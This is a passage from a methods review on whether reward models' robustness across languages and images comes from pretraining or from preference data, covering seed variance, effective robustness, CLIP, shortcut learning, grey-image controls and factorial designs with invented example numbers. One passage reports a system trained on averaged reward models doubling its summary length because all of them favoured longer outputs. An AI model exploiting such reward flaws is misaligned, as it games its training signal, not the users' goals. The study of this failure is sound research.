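The comparison also needs a test that works for both models. A language model can judge translated text, or answers about a written description of a photograph. If the vision-trained version did better on descriptions, it would have learned something useful about visual subjects, since neither model would be given an image.

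### Checkpoints from one pretraining run

Developers of some open models publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during pretraining. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses them to study how language models respond to reinforcement learning with random rewards. Its main model is OLMo 2 7B, and its mathematics tests cover 25 checkpoints from the first stage of pretraining, which ended at about 3.9 trillion tokens, and 12 from a later stage. These checkpoints all have the same architecture and number of parameters.

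A team could turn the same checkpoints into reward models by training each on the same preference pairs. If judgments transfer to other languages because of pretraining, accuracy in those languages should rise from one checkpoint to the next, and might keep rising after English accuracy has levelled off. If the preference data create a shortcut, reward models built on every checkpoint should learn it.

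This design comes closest to isolating the amount of pretraining, but it can't separate amount from breadth, because a later checkpoint has seen more of every language. OLMo 2 is a poor choice for a language experiment, since its pretraining text is mostly English. Its later pretraining stage also changes the mix of data as well as adding tokens, so comparisons within the first stage better isolate the amount. To test breadth, a team would have to pretrain two models on the same number of tokens, one in English and one in many languages. That is expensive, but small models would be enough for a first test.

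### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

Even two backbones with the same design and data source differ by chance. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much these differences affect reward models. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

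On held-out pairs from the training source, the 25 models performed almost identically. At the largest size, their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.8 points on summaries and 0.6 on dialogue. They differed much more when they picked the best of many new responses. The table shows how often two of the largest reward models picked the same response.

| Task | Candidates | Same pretraining run | Different pretraining runs | Chance |
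|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 16 | 56.7% | 40.0% | 6.3% |
| Summaries | 64 | 43.3% | 26.2% | 1.6% |
| Dialogue | 16 | 54.7% | 43.6% | 6.3% |
| Dialogue | 32 | 46.6% | 34.5% | 3.1% |

Reward models from the same pretraining run also shared more errors than models from different runs. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its pick 2.21 higher than the average summary. That gap fell to 1.96 when other models from the same run did the scoring, and to 1.68, about a quarter below the original, when the scoring models had a different pretraining seed.

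This matters for any comparison of backbones. Suppose a team pretrains a type of backbone m times and fine-tunes each copy k times. If σ(pre) and σ(fine) are the standard deviations due to pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, the average accuracy has variance

σ²(pre)/m + σ²(fine)/(mk).

Most researchers download one copy of each backbone, so m is 1, and extra fine-tuning runs don't reduce the pretraining term. If the standard deviation were 1.5 points across pretraining runs and 1 point across fine-tuning runs, five fine-tuning runs on one backbone would leave a standard error of 1.6 points. Five separately pretrained backbones, fine-tuned once each, would reduce it to 0.8. A small difference between Llama and Gemma reward models could therefore come from chance variation between two pretraining runs rather than from the pretraining data.

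The experiment also helps identify errors that do not come from chance. Averaging the scores of five reward models from different pretraining runs raised the win rate on summaries to 90.0%, compared with 87.3% for five from one run and 85.3% for a single model. But when the team used such an average to train a system, its summaries still doubled in length because all five models rewarded longer ones, even though preferred summaries in the training data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. An error that persists across seeds must come from something the models share, such as the preference data, the pretraining corpus or the architecture. The backbones had all learned from the same English corpus, so the study measures the effect of chance in pretraining but not the effect of broader pretraining data.

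### Effective robustness

Whatever the experiment's design, a reward model's accuracy in a new language depends on both its robustness and its general skill, because a model that judges English better often judges Portuguese better too. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to separate the two. In its example, one image classifier falls from 80% accuracy to 75% when the source of the images changes, while another falls from 90% to 76%. The second classifier is still slightly more accurate on the new images, but it lost 14 points instead of 5.

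They define effective robustness as

ρ = out-of-distribution accuracy − β(in-distribution accuracy),

where β gives the out-of-distribution accuracy expected of an ordinary model with that in-distribution accuracy. To find β, they fitted a line to 78 standard classifiers, after rescaling both accuracies so that differences near 0% and 100% count for more.

For a reward model, the in-distribution test could be English and the out-of-distribution test Portuguese. Suppose ordinary reward models keep 70% of their above-chance accuracy in Portuguese, so that

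β(x) = 50 + 0.7(x − 50).

One broad reward model scores 90% in English and 83% in Portuguese, and another scores 80% and 73%. Both have a gap to English of 7 points, so they look equally robust by that measure. But their expected Portuguese scores are 78% and 71%. The first model beats its expected score by 5 points and the second by 2, so the first has higher effective robustness.

Effective robustness also allows for some flaws in translated benchmarks. If translation reverses some labels, ordinary models lose accuracy too, so the baseline also falls. This adjustment only works if the flaws affect all the models about equally.

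High effective robustness (ρ) doesn't guarantee a useful model. Taori and colleagues found that classifiers trained to resist tiny, deliberately chosen pixel changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames. But for one common architecture, this training lowered accuracy on the hardest frames by an average of 8.5 points. They therefore recommend also reporting relative robustness, the change in out-of-distribution accuracy that a method produces. A reward model whose score falls less after a paraphrase because it started lower would fail this check.

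The main obstacle is that β requires many ordinary reward models trained in similar ways. The 40 that Ahrabian and colleagues trained on one dataset would be a good start. The team tested them only in English, so running them on a translated benchmark would provide a baseline without new training.

### How researchers traced CLIP's robustness

Researchers have already had a similar dispute about image classifiers. In 2020, Taori and colleagues tested 204 of them and found that almost no technique gave effective robustness to natural changes in images. Training on larger and more diverse datasets was the main exception, but it added only 1 to 2 points, and one model trained on 300 million images showed no gain.

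CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their captions, was the first approach to make large gains in robustness. On a new version of the standard ImageNet test, it lost about 6 points, while most classifiers lost about 12. Training on language seemed a likely cause, but CLIP also differed from earlier classifiers in other ways.

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes separately: the number of training images, their source, the captions, the text prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss. This loss trains a model to match each image with its own caption.

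"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" tested whether training on captions makes a model robust. It recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet images, then compared a model trained on this text with one trained on ordinary class labels for the same images. Both had about the same effective robustness, well below CLIP's, so captions alone did not make a model robust.

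They then ran the opposite test, keeping the images diverse but removing nearly all the language. They took a model trained on 15 million web images without text and fine-tuned it using class names found by a simple search of the captions. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the changed test sets. A CLIP model trained on the same images with full captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two models had similar effective robustness.

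Earlier experiments had shown that randomly removing training images lowers accuracy but not effective robustness, which ruled out the number of images as the explanation. The test prompts and the contrastive loss also made little difference to robustness. Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP was robust because its training images were diverse. Captions helped indirectly, by letting developers use web images that nobody had labelled.

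Vision-language reward models might likewise owe their robustness to varied data rather than to handling two types of input. But CLIP was robust when used without fine-tuning, and Fang and colleagues cite earlier work in which effective robustness declined almost steadily during fine-tuning. Developers fine-tune nearly all reward models, so a robust backbone may not produce a robust reward model.

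### Failures that pretraining can and cannot repair

In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) found that pretraining helps image classifiers with failures of extrapolation but not with failures caused by biased training data. This distinction offers a way to predict when a pretrained backbone will help. A classifier trained only on daytime photographs has to extrapolate to classify one taken at night. If instead 90% of the cats in the training data are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, the classifier may learn to rely on this bias in the background and fail on outdoor cats, even though the training data included some.

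They explain this with a simple linear classifier. If training starts from weights w(start), it ends at

w(final) = w(data) + the part of w(start) perpendicular to all the training inputs.

Suppose pretraining gives a classifier weights of 0.2 for one feature and 0.7 for another, and only the first feature varies in the training inputs. Training might change the first weight to 3, whatever its starting value, but it leaves the second at 0.7. Pretraining therefore affects only how the classifier treats the second feature. If the first feature is a shortcut, better pretraining doesn't stop the classifier from relying on it.

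Experiments with real image models showed the same pattern. Pretrained models had almost no effective robustness when a tint predicted the class in the training images but not in the test images. They had substantial effective robustness when the test introduced tints or upside-down images that were absent from training. On the new version of the ImageNet test, which closely resembles the original, none of 55 pretrained models gained more than 1.8 points.

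A team could train reward models with different backbones on the same English preference pairs, in which the worse answers contain a telltale phrase. They could then test whether each model works in Portuguese, which requires extrapolation, and whether it relies on the phrase, which is a bias in the data. If pretraining helps reward models extrapolate but doesn't correct for biases in their training data, a model with a more broadly pretrained backbone should do better in Portuguese but still learn the phrase. The pretraining explanation would then be right about failures in Portuguese, and the preference-data explanation about reliance on the phrase.

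The theory does not carry over exactly, because a new reward head has no pretrained weights. Pretraining would have to help through the backbone, by giving Portuguese answers internal states within the range that the English pairs already cover.

Pretraining and clean data can also complement each other. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, so a model that predicts hair colour can use gender as a shortcut. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 32 photographs of women and made a copy of each with only the hair colour changed. A pretrained model fine-tuned on these 64 images was more robust than one fine-tuned on all of CelebA. Models trained from scratch needed many more edited images to reach similar accuracy. An equivalent experiment for reward models would fine-tune a broadly pretrained backbone on a small set of preference pairs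 in which only the relevant fact changes.

### Removed, grey and swapped images

Accuracy on image pairs can rise without the reward model learning anything from images. Researchers can check this by changing the images in training, in testing or in both. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (October 2026) changes them in both, using a model that answers questions. The team trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on geometry problems with the real diagram, a caption in its place, no image or a plain grey image. Before training, the model answered 17.5% of test questions correctly with the real diagram. The table shows how many points each version gained.

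| Training input | Tested with real images | Tested with grey images | Tested without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real image | 23.8 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Caption | 17.1 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| No image | 13.7 | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| Grey image | 12.5 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

The model trained on grey images, which contained no information, got about half of the full gain, and the 7-billion-parameter version got 78%. But these gains nearly disappeared when the team removed the test images. A model can therefore depend on an image when it answers, even if it didn't learn to do so from images. Removing images only at test time would not have shown this.

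The team then built a task that could not be solved from the text. The model saw a chart of labelled points and answered questions such as "What is the x-coordinate of the lowest point?" Each question came with two versions of a chart, and the correct answer often differed between them. Training with real charts raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 42.5% to 87.5%, but its accuracy fell to zero when it was tested with grey charts. After 30 steps, models trained on grey charts and tested on real ones had gained almost nothing, while those trained on real charts had improved by about 30 percentage points. The reward was the same as before, so the difference came from the task.

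Researchers could extend the experiment, which did not train a reward model, by using the same four training inputs with preference pairs. Li, Wen and colleagues did part of this when they trained reward models without images, and the models lost little accuracy on pairs from the same source. A more informative version would use pairs that a text-only model cannot rank.

Each way of withholding the image has side effects. Deleting it also changes the format of the prompt, which can disrupt a model that has always received an image. A grey image keeps the format but is unlike anything in ordinary training data. A photograph from another prompt looks natural but may lead to a confident error. If accuracy falls by a similar amount in all three cases, the missing content is the most likely cause.

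The strictest control replaces the image with one that changes the right answer, such as a photograph of a bill with no service charge. If the model gets credit only when it ranks the two responses correctly for both photographs, a scalar reward model that ignores the image scores zero, while random guessing scores 25%. The charts also include pairs where the image changes but the answer does not, so using both types of pair tests invariance as well as sensitivity.

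### A worked factorial design

Changing one thing at a time can miss interactions, in which the effect of one change depends on another. A factorial design avoids this by training a reward model for every combination of changes. Suppose a team takes a language model and its vision-trained version, each at two sizes. It trains each of the four twice on the same number of preference pairs, once with all pairs in English and once with a mix of languages. It then tests the eight resulting reward models on the same text-only pairs in Swahili. The accuracies below are invented.

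| Size | Visual pretraining | English preferences | Multilingual preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | No | 60% | 69% |
| Small | Yes | 61% | 71% |
| Large | No | 71% | 74% |
| Large | Yes | 73% | 77% |

The main effect of visual pretraining is the average of the four models that have it minus the average of the four that don't:

(61 + 71 + 73 + 77)/4 − (60 + 69 + 71 + 74)/4 = 70.5 − 68.5 = 2 points.

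By the same method, multilingual preferences add 6.5 points and size adds 8.5. Comparing only the broadest model with the narrowest would show a difference of 17 points, of which visual pretraining accounts for 2.

The effect of multilingual preference data also depends on model size. It adds an average of 9.5 points to the small models and 3.5 to the large ones, an interaction of 3.5 − 9.5 = −6 points. A team that tested only small models would overestimate how much a large model gains from preferences in other languages.

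To detect an effect as small as 2 points, the team needs enough test pairs. When two models judge the same n pairs, only those that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference between them. If such pairs make up a share d of the total, and the true difference in accuracy is δ, the number needed is roughly

n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ².

The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the models disagree in this way on 20% of pairs, then d = 0.20, δ = 0.02 and n is about 3,900. If they disagree on only 10%, about 2,000 pairs are enough. If each model were tested on a separate set of pairs, with accuracies near 70%, each set would need about 8,200 pairs. M-RewardBench has 2,869 pairs per language, which at 20% disagreement is enough to reliably detect a difference of about 2.3 points in one language, slightly larger than the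 2-point target.

A main effect averages four comparisons between models. If the errors in those comparisons were independent, detecting it would take about 980 pairs, a quarter of the roughly 3,900 needed for a single comparison. Hard pairs tend to be hard for every model, so the real number is probably between 980 and 3,900. If the errors are independent, an interaction of the same size needs about four times as many pairs as a main effect.

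Adding test pairs does not reduce the random variation between training runs. If repeated runs of the same model had a standard deviation of 2 points in Swahili, the main effect estimated from one run of each of the eight models would have a standard error of 1.4 points. The team would need about four runs of each model, or 32 in total, to have the same 80% chance of detecting a 2-point effect. Eisenstein and colleagues' results show why some of those runs should start from separately pretrained backbones.

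### What published work already fills

The English-trained R3 judges and the multilingual mR3 judges already cover the four combinations without visual pretraining. On M-RewardBench, mR3 led R3 by 3.0 points with 4 billion parameters and by 1.1 with 14 billion, an interaction of −1.9 points, which is in the same direction as in the invented example.

At both sizes, mR3 was trained on far more examples than R3, as well as on more languages, so its lead combines the effects of both.

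The combinations with visual pretraining are harder to compare. *BaseReward* and *UnifiedReward* are vision-language reward models, but neither study was designed to vary the language of the preferences. *Lost in Translation* fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL judge on preferences in 25 languages, but did not train an English-only version or fine-tune the 32-billion-parameter judge. Subtracting one study's scores from another's would also mix in differences in training recipe and output format.

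A team could cover all eight combinations with existing backbones by training the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and Qwen3-VL, each once on English text preferences and once on the same number of multilingual ones. Doubling the number of parameters is a weak test of the effect of size, but the experiment would separate the effect of visual pretraining from that of multilingual preferences within one model family.
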